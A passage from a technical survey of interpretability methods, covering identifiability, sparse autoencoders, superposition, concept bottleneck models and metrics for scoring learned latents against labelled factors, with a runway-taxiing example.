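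Consecutive video frames are an obvious source of pairs for the runway. The light and the runway hardly change between two frames, so such pairs could help separate content from style. But an aircraft that turns while taxiing also moves sideways. If offset and angle nearly always change together, the pairs do little to separate them. A simulator could supply pairs in which only the offset or only the angle changes.

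### Auxiliary variables

Another remedy uses an extra recorded variable, such as the weather or the time of the recording. As Locatello, Poole and colleagues describe this approach, the factors must be independent of one another once the extra variable *w* is known:

*p*(*v* | *w*) = ∏ᵢ *p*(*v*ᵢ | *w*)

Suppose *w* records whether the day was calm or windy, and wind triples the spread of the offset but doesn't affect the angle. On calm days, the rotated latents are independent, as before. On windy days, the offset has a variance of 9 and the angle a variance of 1, so the rotated latents have a covariance of (9 − 1)/2 = 4. Requiring the latents to be independent on both kinds of day therefore rules out the rotated encoder.

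This works only because the wind affects the two factors differently. If it affected neither, the rotated latents would be independent on every day and *w* would be useless. The independence assumption may also fail on the runway, because steering can correlate offset and angle even among recordings from the same kind of day.

### What training fixes in a language model

No simulator generates the text that language models learn from, and there is no agreed list of factors behind it. Some recent theory therefore compares the latents of one model with those of another, instead of with the world. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that turn a text *x* into a list of latents *f*(*x*) and have another list of numbers *t*(*y*) for each possible next token *y*, a token being a word or part of a word.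 The probability of each token is

*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp(*f*(*x*) · *t*(*y*))

If two such models give every token the same probability after every text, their latents are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the dot product of *f*(*x*) with the difference between the tokens' lists, so enough ratios determine *f*(*x*) once those lists are fixed. The result requires the latents and the token lists to vary in every direction. GPT-2, an early language model, easily meets the condition for tokens because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer latents.

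Two separately trained models never agree exactly, and near agreement does not guarantee similar latents. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the average difference between two models' probabilities can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation relates their latents. In their construction, both models give the same token the highest probability after every text but arrange their token vectors differently. Lengthening these vectors pushes that token's probability close to 1 in both models, so the probabilities converge while the latents stay as different as before. The team also trained image classifiers on small photographs and found that some performed about equally well but had substantially different latents. In tests on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar latents, so the problem may shrink with size.

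These results concern the last layer before the output. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) gives conditions under which the latents of inner layers are also nearly fixed up to a rigid transformation, which preserves all distances. The remaining error depends on how much the later layers stretch or shrink small distances. This result is useful for comparing models, but individual latents may still be mixed, because a rigid transformation can be a rotation by 45 degrees. Agreement between two models also does not show that either represents a concept correctly.

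### Sparse changes between texts

Separating a linear mix into individual concepts requires a further assumption. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) assume that only some concepts change between two texts. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in appeal, colour and texture but not in shape or object. They take the difference between a language model's latents for the two texts and train a sparse autoencoder on many such differences, without labels for which concepts changed.

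Under three of the theory's four assumptions, an autoencoder that perfectly reconstructs the differences recovers the changes in the concepts up to a linear mix. The first is that the language model's latents are a linear function of the concepts. The second is that, among the concepts that vary, no concept's direction in those latents is a combination of the others' directions. The third is that the observed changes together cover every possible direction of change.

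The fourth assumption is that the changes are diverse. For each concept, some pairs must leave it unchanged, and together those pairs must include changes in every other concept. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues then limit the average number of active latents to the average number of concepts that change. An autoencoder that still mixed concepts would exceed this limit, so the concepts are recovered up to reordering and rescaling. For instance, if only the language of a text changes, an unmixed autoencoder has one active latent, but one whose latents are rotated by 45 degrees has two. If language and gender always changed together, both autoencoders would typically have two active latents, and counting them would not reveal the mixing.

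The limit depends on a number that nobody knows for real text, and the practical method replaces the count with a sum of absolute values. In tests on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the method recovered concepts well from simple word pairs. On a set with correlated concepts, the average correlation between concepts and their matched latents was 0.90, compared with 0.58 for GemmaScope, a public collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders. On texts about refusing requests, the figures were 0.62 and 0.61. The assumptions seem to fit word pairs much better than ordinary prose, where the full list of concepts is also less clear.

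### Why a recovered latent still has no name

Even the strongest form of identifiability leaves the order of the latents undetermined. The theory of sparse changes can guarantee that some latent represents gender, but not which one. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues identified it by choosing the latent that correlated most strongly with the gender labels in a collection of biographies. They also suggest adding each latent's direction to the language model in turn and reading the text it generates. This needs no labelled data set, but a person who judges that the text has become more feminine is still supplying a label.

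Labels also determine the sign and unit of each latent. Suppose a theorem guarantees that two latents are the offset and the angle up to reordering and rescaling, and that an aircraft 3 metres to the right at −7 degrees has the latents −6 and 14. The first latent could be the offset times −2 and the second the angle times −2, or the first could be the angle times 6/7 and the second the offset times 14/3. A second labelled image, at 5 metres and 2 degrees, distinguishes the two cases, because its latents would be −10 and −4 in the first case and about 1.7 and 23.3 in the second.

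Two exact labels are enough here only because the theorem rules out every other possibility. If its assumptions are false, the two labelled images could fit a wrong interpretation of the latents, or fit the right one by luck even though the latents don't match the factors on other images. A verifier therefore needs more labelled images to test whether the guarantee holds. Concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders trained with labels assign a concept to each chosen latent during training, so the verifier doesn't have to work out afterwards which concept each one represents.

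## Ways of tying latents to labels

If ordinary training already produced one latent per concept, nobody would need to assign concepts to latents during training. The obvious latents to examine are a network's *neurons*, the units in each layer that output a single number. Many researchers gave up on neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. For example, a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*, and neither "cat" nor "car" would be a correct label for it.

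### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons gives each concept a direction in the space of neuron values instead of its own neuron. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles.

Suppose two neurons represent three concepts, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The reading for a concept is the dot product of the neuron values with its direction, with any negative result replaced by zero. If only the first concept is present, the neuron values are (1, 0) and the readings are 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are present, the values add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right two concepts show up at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel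 out and every reading is zero.

Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at a time. In the example, the first neuron's value changes with all three concepts, so it would match any single label poorly, even though each concept has its own direction.

### Sparse autoencoders and feature splitting

A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions without labels. Its encoder turns the activations *h* of one layer into the longer list of latents *z*, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activations from them:

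*z* = ReLU(*Uh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Wz* + *c*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of *W* is the direction that belongs to one latent. Training adjusts *U*, *W*, *b* and *c* to minimise

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σᵢ |*z*ᵢ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second penalises active latents, and λ sets the balance between them. For example, *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the 768 activations at one layer of GPT-2 as about 10,000 latents.

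The penalty can split a concept across several latents even when the network represents it with a single direction. Suppose a network has one direction for "runway" and another, at right angles to it, for "wet". An autoencoder with one latent for each must set both to 1 for a wet runway, which gives a penalty of 2λ. A single latent for "wet runway", pointing halfway between the two directions, reconstructs the same activations with a value of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. If the autoencoder has spare latents, it can therefore lower its loss by using one for wet runways and another for dry ones. No latent then stands for runways in general, and a verifier who compared the dry-runway latent with the label "runway" would find it at zero on every wet runway. This *feature splitting* makes completeness low, which fits the finding by Mueller and colleagues that probes needed about ten latents per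 concept.

Sparse autoencoders also reconstruct the activations imperfectly, so their latents describe an approximation of the network. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) found that earlier methods for image models mostly lost accuracy to get latents with a single meaning. Their method avoids the error by splitting neurons directly. It collects the image regions that activate a neuron most strongly and groups them by which units in the previous layer caused the activation. It then divides the neuron's incoming weights among several subunits, one per group, whose values always add up to the neuron's original value. A neuron that responds to dogs, violins and oceans could become three subunits without changing the network's output. The method uses no labels, so someone still has to name the subunits.

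### Evidence on single neurons

Experiments on very small networks suggest that ordinary training can leave concepts badly disorganised. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so researchers can run it on every input and display each neuron's values as an image. The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones should have offspring. The other had the same architecture but random initial weights, and the team trained it to copy the picture by gradient descent, the standard method.

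The trained copy's image looked identical to the Picbreeder network's, but the two networks represented it differently. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight could alter the height of the mouth and little else. In the copy, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing a weight distorted the whole skull. Kumar and colleagues call such a representation fractured, because it splits one concept into disconnected pieces, and entangled, because separate concepts interfere with each other. Changes in random directions had similar effects, which makes it unlikely that the copy merely contained a rotated version of the same concepts.

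The right test image will eventually reveal a shortcut like those Geirhos and colleagues studied, but no test of outputs could tell the two skull networks apart, because they give the same output for every input. However, each network draws only one picture, and the team judged the neurons by eye. It is a hypothesis that large models have the same problem. The evidence includes GPT-3, an older language model, correctly adding up pencils, pens and erasers but failing with chickens, ducks and geese.

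In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative values separately, about 90% had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In the last layer of an improved InceptionV1 with the same size and training data, 99–100% of neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. A neuron that responded to both cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of press coverage. The same summary reports that Chris Potts, a Stanford researcher, objected that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch.

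Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one includes. These choices matter a great deal for a check against labels. A neuron can be interpretable without matching any concept on a verifier's list. For example, one neuron in the essay began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The connection is easy to understand once someone has traced it, but the label "contains iy" would be wrong for some of the neuron's activations.

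In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when a text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its effect on the output has one meaning, but a label based on its inputs, such as "biblical text", would fail on passages about passwords. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. This also points to reasonable modularity and low completeness.

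Another obstacle is that models use too many neurons for anyone to label by hand, even if every neuron had a clear meaning. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

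Some of the disagreement may come from looking at different parts of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that a transformer represents independent factors in separate sets of dimensions at right angles to each other. Five independent factors with three values each have 243 combinations, but tracking each factor's probabilities separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10 numbers. A probe could use labels to find a factor's set of dimensions even if no single neuron matched that factor.

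A network might also learn more regular latents if training rewarded them. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, object that research such as Cammarata's mainly describes representations and does not evaluate how good they are. They train an autoencoder to compress a network's activations and reward the network for making them easy to compress. In a test on division in modular arithmetic, where whole numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, a small transformer trained this way needed about one-twelfth as many steps before it could solve new problems. The method also made the neurons of picture-drawing networks visibly more regular. But it uses no labels, so the latents are still unnamed.

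In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out individual neurons to detect harmful text, without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels.

### Concept bottleneck models

The most direct way to impose labels is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced for image classification in 2020. An encoder *g* predicts each labelled concept *c*ⱼ from the image *x*, and a head *f* predicts the answer *y* from those predictions alone. One can train both together by minimising

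loss(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ Σⱼ loss(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ)

A concept bottleneck model first predicts labelled concepts from its input, then computes its answer from those concepts. When steering along a runway, the concepts might be "left of the centreline" and "pointing left", and the answer a steering command. Training penalises errors in the concept predictions as well as in the answer. This ties each latent to its label, so a verifier knows from the start which latent to compare with which concept. A person can also correct a wrong concept prediction and see how the steering command changes. Koh and colleagues reported that these models were about as accurate as ordinary networks at grading knee X-rays and identifying birds.

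This approach requires a label for every concept on every training image. Even with these labels, a latent may contain more than its own concept, because its exact value can carry extra information that helps the head make predictions. This problem is called leakage.

### Reserving latents in a language model

Yang and colleagues wanted named latents without rebuilding the language model. Their method, AlignSAE, attaches a sparse autoencoder to one layer of a trained model and reserves one latent for each labelled concept. The other latents, 10,000 in the main experiment, have no assigned concept. The autoencoder is first trained to reconstruct the layer's activations, and then the labels are introduced.

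For the main experiment, the team trained GPT-2 on the biographies of 1,000 invented people and asked it questions about six attributes, such as birth city, university and employer. The attribute that a question asks for is its concept label. If *r* is the correct attribute, the loss that ties the reserved latents to the labels is

−log(exp(*z*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ))

where the sum runs over all six reserved latents. When the six are equal, the loss is 1.79. When the correct one is 5 and the others are 0, it is 0.03. Another term penalises correlation between the reserved and free latents, to discourage the free ones from duplicating a concept. A further term requires the reserved latent to help predict the answer itself, so training also uses the answers as labels.

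At the seventh of GPT-2's 12 layers, the correct reserved latent was the most active of the six on every test question with familiar wording and on 91.2% of questions with new wording. An ordinary sparse autoencoder spread each concept over hundreds to thousands of latents, depending on the layer, compared with about one after training with labels. These counts are based on how evenly a concept's average activation spreads over the latents, so a concept divided equally between two latents has a count of two. But the published formula for AlignSAE covers only the six reserved latents, so its count could not have exceeded six. The low count shows that the reserved latents don't share concepts, but not that the concepts are absent from the 10,000 free latents.

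The *swap experiment* tested whether the reserved latents could change GPT-2's answers. The team asked about one attribute and added the direction of another attribute's latent to the activations at the seventh layer. A swap succeeded if the model then gave the correct value of the second attribute for the same person. In one case, GPT-2 answered a question about a birth date with "Wesleyan University". At the best strength, 84.7% of swaps succeeded according to the main results, although the abstract reports 94.8%. The rate was 54% at half that strength and 23% at five times that strength. In most failed swaps at the best strength, GPT-2 still gave the right kind of answer but the wrong value, such as the wrong city.

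A good match with labels did not ensure this control. When the team removed the penalty on correlation with the free latents, the correct reserved latent was still the most active on 68.9% of questions with new wording, but only 4.6% of swaps succeeded. The gap was even larger for questions that combine two relations, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" For these, the reserved latents matched the labels perfectly, yet only 7.86% of swaps succeeded. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these answers from many positions in the text, whereas the swap changes only one.

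They also caution that the one-to-one match results from the training with labels and may not reflect how GPT-2 itself organises the information. GPT-2's weights stay fixed while the autoencoder learns, and the reserved latents are part of the autoencoder. A verifier who finds these latents correct has shown that the autoencoder reads the layer correctly.

### Writing the concepts in by hand

El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, go further and let the labels decide which latents are active. They worked with the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, which turns a written prompt into about 1.3 million numbers before drawing anything. Each concept, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback", gets a block of ten latents. If a prompt contains the concept, its block holds ten learned values, which are the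 same for every such prompt. Otherwise the block is zero. Training learns these values, together with a decoder *W*, by minimising

‖*X* − *W*σ(*Y*)‖

where *X* holds the numbers for all the prompts, *Y* holds the blocks, and σ is a simple function such as ReLU. There is no penalty on active latents because the labels already fix how many are active.

The team wrote about 1,500 prompts from a list of concepts, so the labels required no extra work, and training took 12 minutes. They then replaced the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair, in scenes where the training prompts had never combined blond hair with blue eyes. The hair changed colour in every image they inspected, more than 50 in total. Other parts of the image sometimes changed too, and the team notes that hair colour may be an easy case.

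The version of this design that the team tested has no encoder, so it can't read the concepts from a new input, which limits its use for verification. A proposed version with an encoder still uses the labels to set the blocks of absent concepts to zero. Comparing those latents with the same labels would be circular, because the two would agree about which concepts are absent however badly the encoder worked. The swaps are better evidence, since they test whether a block has the effect that its name implies.

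### Fixing a concept in place with few labels

A verifier who cares about only a few concepts may not need most of the labels these methods use. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested this on small autoencoders that compress a colour into four or five latents and reconstruct it. They tried to put red on the first latent. About 83 of the 96,064 training colours, or 0.09%, were labelled "red".

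The network rescales its latents so that the list *ẑ* always has length 1. For each colour labelled red, training adds the penalty

1 − *ẑ* · *v*

where *v* = (1, 0, 0, 0) is the chosen anchor. The penalty is 0 when the latents point exactly at the anchor and 0.5 when they are 60 degrees away. Another penalty applies to every pair of colours, labelled or not, and spreads them out. It raises the dot product of their latents to the hundredth power, which gives 0.37 for a dot product of 0.99 but almost nothing for 0.9. The loss also includes the usual reconstruction error.

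All 60 networks trained this way developed the intended arrangement. To test whether the first latent represented only red, Fraser and Wielopolski deleted it from the network with the most selective response. The error on red rose from 0 to 0.33, which is what random colours would give. The error didn't change on lime, purple and grey, but it rose by 0.34 on cyan. The labels had pulled red towards the anchor without keeping other colours off the same latent. A verifier who checked only whether red colours landed near the anchor would have missed the latent's effect on cyan.

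A second design fixed the problem without more labels. It added a penalty that pushed all colours away from the first latent, strongly at the start of training and more weakly later, so that only the labelled reds were pulled back to it. Deleting the latent then raised the error on red by 0.34 and left the error on cyan unchanged. Fraser and Wielopolski report in a conference summary that, across all colours, the R² between the increase in error and similarity to red rose from 0.37 to 0.98. The encoders had only one or two hidden layers of 10 to 16 units, and colour is an unusually simple subject. It is not yet known whether so few labels would be enough to tie a concept like deception to a specific latent in a large language model.

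### What the labels cost and what they leave out

How much accuracy is lost depends on whether the rest of the network has to use the labelled latents. A concept bottleneck model has to use them, so its final answer suffers if the list of concepts omits something relevant. AlignSAE doesn't affect GPT-2's answers as long as a verifier only reads the latents. Feeding the reconstruction back into the model could change the answers, because the reconstruction is imperfect. Its error was about 1,100 times larger at the seventh layer than at the first layer, where the reserved latents hardly matched the labels. This comparison is rough because activations differ between layers.

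AlignSAE's largest test had 91 relations from a public database of facts. The correct latent was the most active for 98.7% of training questions but only 75.7% of questions with new wording or new people, compared with 1.1% for guessing. Two relations, one with four examples and the other with six, did noticeably worse than the rest, so a longer list of concepts also needs enough labels for the rare ones. A working language model has far more than 91 concepts, and the model tested, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, is tiny by current standards.

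No list of concepts is complete, and each design handles unlisted concepts differently. In a concept bottleneck model, an unlisted concept has no latent, so information about it is either lost or leaks into the latents of other concepts. The same can happen in the method of El Harzli and colleagues. If every prompt with a boat also mentioned a cap, and "cap" was not on the list, the block for "boat" would have to encode both, and inserting a boat into another picture might also add a cap. With anchoring, training determines how unlisted concepts are arranged in the remaining dimensions. Without the extra penalty, an unlisted concept can also end up in a reserved dimension, as cyan did.

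AlignSAE leaves the most room for unlisted concepts, with thousands of free, unlabeled latents. If someone applied it to TaxiNet and reserved latents for offset and angle, information about shadows would probably end up in the free latents. TaxiNet's later layers would still receive the original activations, which include that information. The two reserved latents could therefore match their labels on every image even if a shadow was changing the steering.

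## Scoring latents against labelled factors

The third premise is that labelled data can show whether an encoder's latents follow the intended factors. A verifier gathers inputs with recorded factor values, matches latents to factors and computes a score. The verifier then compares that score with one from an encoder that ought to fail, and decides whether the latents match the factors well enough. A bad encoder can pass if any of these steps goes wrong.

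### Valentin's two tests

Valentin proposes two tests, both based on linear regression. The first predicts each content factor from all the content latents. For the offset *a* and two latents, the model is

*a* = β₁*z*₁ + β₂*z*₂ + constant + error

Fitting it to labelled images gives an estimate β̂ⱼ of each coefficient. The t-statistic divides the estimate by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample:

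*T*ⱼ = β̂ⱼ / √(σ̂² (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹ⱼⱼ)

Here *X* holds the latents, with one row per image, and σ̂² is the estimated variance of the errors. A coefficient of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.01 has a *T* of 50. If a latent added nothing to the prediction, *T* would fall outside the range of about −2 to 2 in only 5% of samples, so a value outside that range counts as evidence that the latent predicts the factor. The encoder passes if exactly one latent predicts each content factor and no latent predicts more than one.

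The second test predicts each style factor, such as the time of day, from the same content latents. The encoder passes if none of the coefficients is significant.

Both tests assume straight-line relationships. An offset latent equal to *a*³ would pass the first test because it alone predicts the offset, even though it does not preserve distances. The second test can miss a style effect entirely. Suppose low sun shifts the offset latent by the same amount in the early morning and the late evening, but not at noon. The latent depends on the time of day, but a straight line fitted to the two has a slope of zero.

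The number of images also matters. No trained encoder separates factors perfectly, so with enough images even slight mixing becomes statistically significant and the encoder fails the first test. With few images, hardly anything is significant, so a poor encoder passes the second test. Testing many factors also adds false positives. Two content latents and 20 style factors give 40 coefficients, and at the 5% level even a flawless encoder would produce two significant ones on average.

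### Showing that an effect is absent

The second test uses a non-significant coefficient as proof that the latent does not depend on the style factor, but a real effect can be non-significant if the sample is small or the data are noisy. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call this inference one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, cites an estimate that around half of research papers make it.

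Valentin's second test could easily miss the 20-centimetre shift in the offset latent when a shadow crosses the picture. Suppose that offsets vary evenly over the 20-metre range and that half the images contain a shadow, whatever the offset. The correlation between the latent and the shadow is then only 0.017, because the aircraft's real movements change the latent far more than the shadow does. With 500 images, the test would detect the shadow's effect about 7% of the time, barely more often than it would raise a false alarm. It would need about 26,000 images to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

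Reversing the regression helps a great deal, because predicting the latent from the true offset, the true angle and the presence of a shadow stops the aircraft's movements from counting as noise. If the latent otherwise differs from the offset by about half a metre, 500 images give the estimated shift a standard error of 4.5 centimetres. A 20-centimetre shift then has a *T* of about 4.5.

Even this version cannot prove that a shift is exactly zero. Tomek and colleagues recommend *equivalence testing*, which tests whether the effect is too small to matter. The verifier chooses bounds in advance and runs two one-sided tests, one to show that the effect is below the upper bound and one to show that it is above the lower bound. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies within the bounds.

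If the estimated shift is 20 centimetres, the interval with 500 images runs from about 13 to 27 centimetres. The encoder passes if the bounds are ±30 centimetres and fails if they are ±10. With only 50 images, the interval would run from about −3 to 43 centimetres. The shift would not be significant, so the encoder would pass an ordinary test, but the equivalence test with bounds of ±30 would be inconclusive. With large samples, a trace of mixing can be statistically significant, but the encoder still passes the equivalence test if the interval lies within the bounds.

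Someone has to justify the bounds, which on the runway could be done by finding out how large an offset error the controller tolerates. Halsey notes that equivalence tests also exist for correlations, and describes the Bayes factor as an alternative. The Bayes factor compares the probability of the data if there is no effect with their probability over a range of plausible effects. A ratio of 3 in favour of no effect is moderate evidence, and 10 is strong.

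### The mean correlation coefficient and R²

Researchers who compare encoders usually want one number. The *mean correlation coefficient*, or MCC, pairs each factor with a different latent, choosing the pairs that make the total correlation as high as possible. With *d* factors and π(*j*) for the latent paired with factor *j*, it is

MCC = (1/*d*) max over π of Σⱼ |corr(*v*ⱼ, *z*π(ⱼ))|

The ordinary version uses Pearson correlation, which is perfect only when the points lie on a straight line. Another version uses Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and is perfect whenever the latent always rises or always falls as the factor increases.

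R² is the share of a factor's variance explained by a linear probe's predictions, averaged over factors. The probe predicts each factor from all the latents, so R² doesn't depend on the pairing. If offset and angle are independent and, after rescaling, their values are evenly spread over the same range, the scores for the three grades of recovery are as follows.

| Latents | MCC (Pearson) | MCC (Spearman) | R² |
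|---|---|---|---|
| 2*a*; −*b* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *a*³; *b*³ | 0.92 | 1 | 0.84 |
| *a* + *b*; *a* − *b* | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1 |

Pearson MCC is perfect only when the latents match the factors up to reordering and rescaling. Spearman MCC is also perfect when each factor is separately distorted by a monotonic function. R² is perfect for any invertible linear mix of the factors, so on its own it cannot show that a single latent represents the offset. MCC and R² are more informative together than either is alone. For example, the mixed latents have the same MCC, 0.71, as latents that each contain one factor plus an equal amount of noise, but the mixed latents have an R² of 1 and the noisy ones have an R² of 0.5.

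*Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) divides the metrics this way, using MCC where its theory guarantees recovery of individual factors and R² after alignment where it guarantees recovery of only a group of factors. Many papers report a single score. In a review of 62 papers on recovering factors, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues counted 25 that relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI.

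For language models, Mueller and colleagues adapted MCC by splitting a concept with several values, such as subject area, into one yes-or-no concept per value. Supervised probes generally scored well above sparse autoencoders, whose scores were far from perfect, partly because of feature splitting. The autoencoders' high informativeness and explicitness indicate that they recovered the concepts up to a linear mix, but a verifier can treat one latent as one concept only if modularity and completeness are also high.

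### Testing the scores themselves

A low score might reflect a bad encoder or an unsuitable score. To separate the two, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues did without training in *Who Guards the Guardians?*. They drew random factor values and computed the latents from them by a formula, so they knew in advance how good each "encoder" was. Most experiments used 1,000 samples, five factors and five random seeds. The team set out four properties that a good score should have:

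1. It depends on the encoder and not on correlations between the factors.
2. It falls when the encoder omits a factor that varies independently, but not when the omitted factor follows from the others.
3. It does not change when an equally good encoder uses more latents.
4. It is near zero for latents that have nothing to do with the factors.

MCC fails the first test because a latent that mixes two correlated factors resembles both of them. Take two factors with the same spread and a correlation of *r*, and the latents *v*₁ + 0.5*v*₂ and *v*₂ + 0.5*v*₁. The covariance of the first latent with its main factor is 1 + 0.5*r*, and the latent's variance is 1 + 0.25 + *r*. By symmetry, the second latent has the same values, so

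MCC = (1 + 0.5*r*) / √(1.25 + *r*)

The score is 0.89 when the factors are uncorrelated and 0.99 when *r* is 0.9, although the mixing is the same. If an aircraft on the runway turned without moving sideways, the offset latent would still change half as much as it would for an equally large change in offset. Offset and angle tend to be correlated in recordings of a well-steered aircraft, so scoring on those recordings would make this encoder look better than it is.

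R² is 1 at both correlations, which is correct if the goal is recovery up to a linear mix. The *D* score avoids the false success but penalises the mixing too heavily. A linear probe must weight the two latents two to one to recover either factor, which gives a *D* of only 0.08. In the team's experiments, *D* also fell almost to zero for moderate mixing, so it could hardly distinguish a mixed encoder from a useless one.

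The team tested the second property with encoders built to recover some of ten factors perfectly and omit the rest. MCC was 1.0 even when only one factor remained, because it averaged only over the pairs that could be formed. R² fell in proportion to the number of missing factors, as it should. The paper is inconsistent about *D*. According to a proof and the summary of results, *D* is 1 with nine factors missing, because a factor that no latent predicts has no weight in the average. But according to the caption for one experiment, *D* declines steadily.

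An encoder can safely omit a factor that is determined by others, as resistance is by temperature in the circuit example. When one factor was the cube of another and the encoder dropped it, R² and *D* correctly stayed near 1. But when the dropped factor depended on two others jointly, as voltage depends on current and resistance, none of the scores showed that the encoder had lost no information.

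The third property matters most for sparse autoencoders, which have far more latents than there are labels. The team spread each factor over a separate group of latents, such as its sine and cosine. The factors were fully recoverable, but MCC fell from about 0.85 with two latents per factor to about 0.65 with ten, because no single latent encoded a whole factor. *D* correctly stayed near 1. When the latents were linear mixes of the factors, however, *D* rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although every latent still mixed several factors. R² fell sharply for one encoder whose latents were nonlinear functions of the factors. All the scores stayed stable only when the latents were rescaled copies of the factors.

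No score that the team tested has all four properties. The results concern idealised encoders, so they show that the scores can mislead but not how often this happens with trained encoders. The team also left out discrete factors, which include most of the yes-or-no concepts that people label in text.

### Scores for pure noise

Two unrelated quantities rarely have a correlation of exactly zero in a finite sample. Over *n* samples, the correlation typically strays from zero by about 1/√*n*. MCC picks the best match for each factor from *m* latents, and the largest of many random correlations can be high. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues estimate the resulting score for noise as at least roughly

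√(2 ln *m* / *n*)

They compared this with the scores of random latents when there were as many latents as factors.

| Latents per sample | Formula | Observed MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | about 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | about 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | about 0.95 |

An MCC of 0.83 would look good in many papers, but here the latents contained no information. The team attributes the gap between the two columns to the small samples, for which the formula's approximations are poor. *D* was moderately inflated, but R² stayed near zero throughout because they computed it on samples not used to train the probe.

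From these results they derive a rule that MCC is unreliable once the number of latents exceeds a tenth of the number of samples, and they say that tests on language models routinely exceed this limit, for example with 4,096 latents and a few hundred samples. But the rule does not fit their formula, where the number of latents enters only as a logarithm. The formula column in the table matches ten latents with 100, 50, 20 and 10 samples. The formula gives about 0.18 for 4,096 latents and 500 samples, which is about eight latents per sample, but 0.21 for nine latents and 100 samples, which is within the limit. With 4,096 latents, the formula would reach 0.83 only if the sample size fell to about 24.

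So an MCC of 0.9 from 4,096 latents and 500 samples is not due to chance, though one of 0.2 could well be. A verifier can avoid relying on either the rule or the formula by choosing the matches on half of the data and computing the correlations on the other half, which removes the advantage of picking the best of many latents. With 250 samples in the second half, correlations due to noise would average about 0.05 regardless of the number of latents.

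### Random encoders that read real activations

A latent can really correlate with a label even though training played no part in finding it, and splitting the data does not detect this. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared trained sparse autoencoders with versions in which one component stayed at its random starting values. The main autoencoders represented one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents. For each concept, such as a text's sentiment or a person's profession, the team selected the latent whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the concept, then trained a probe on that latent alone.

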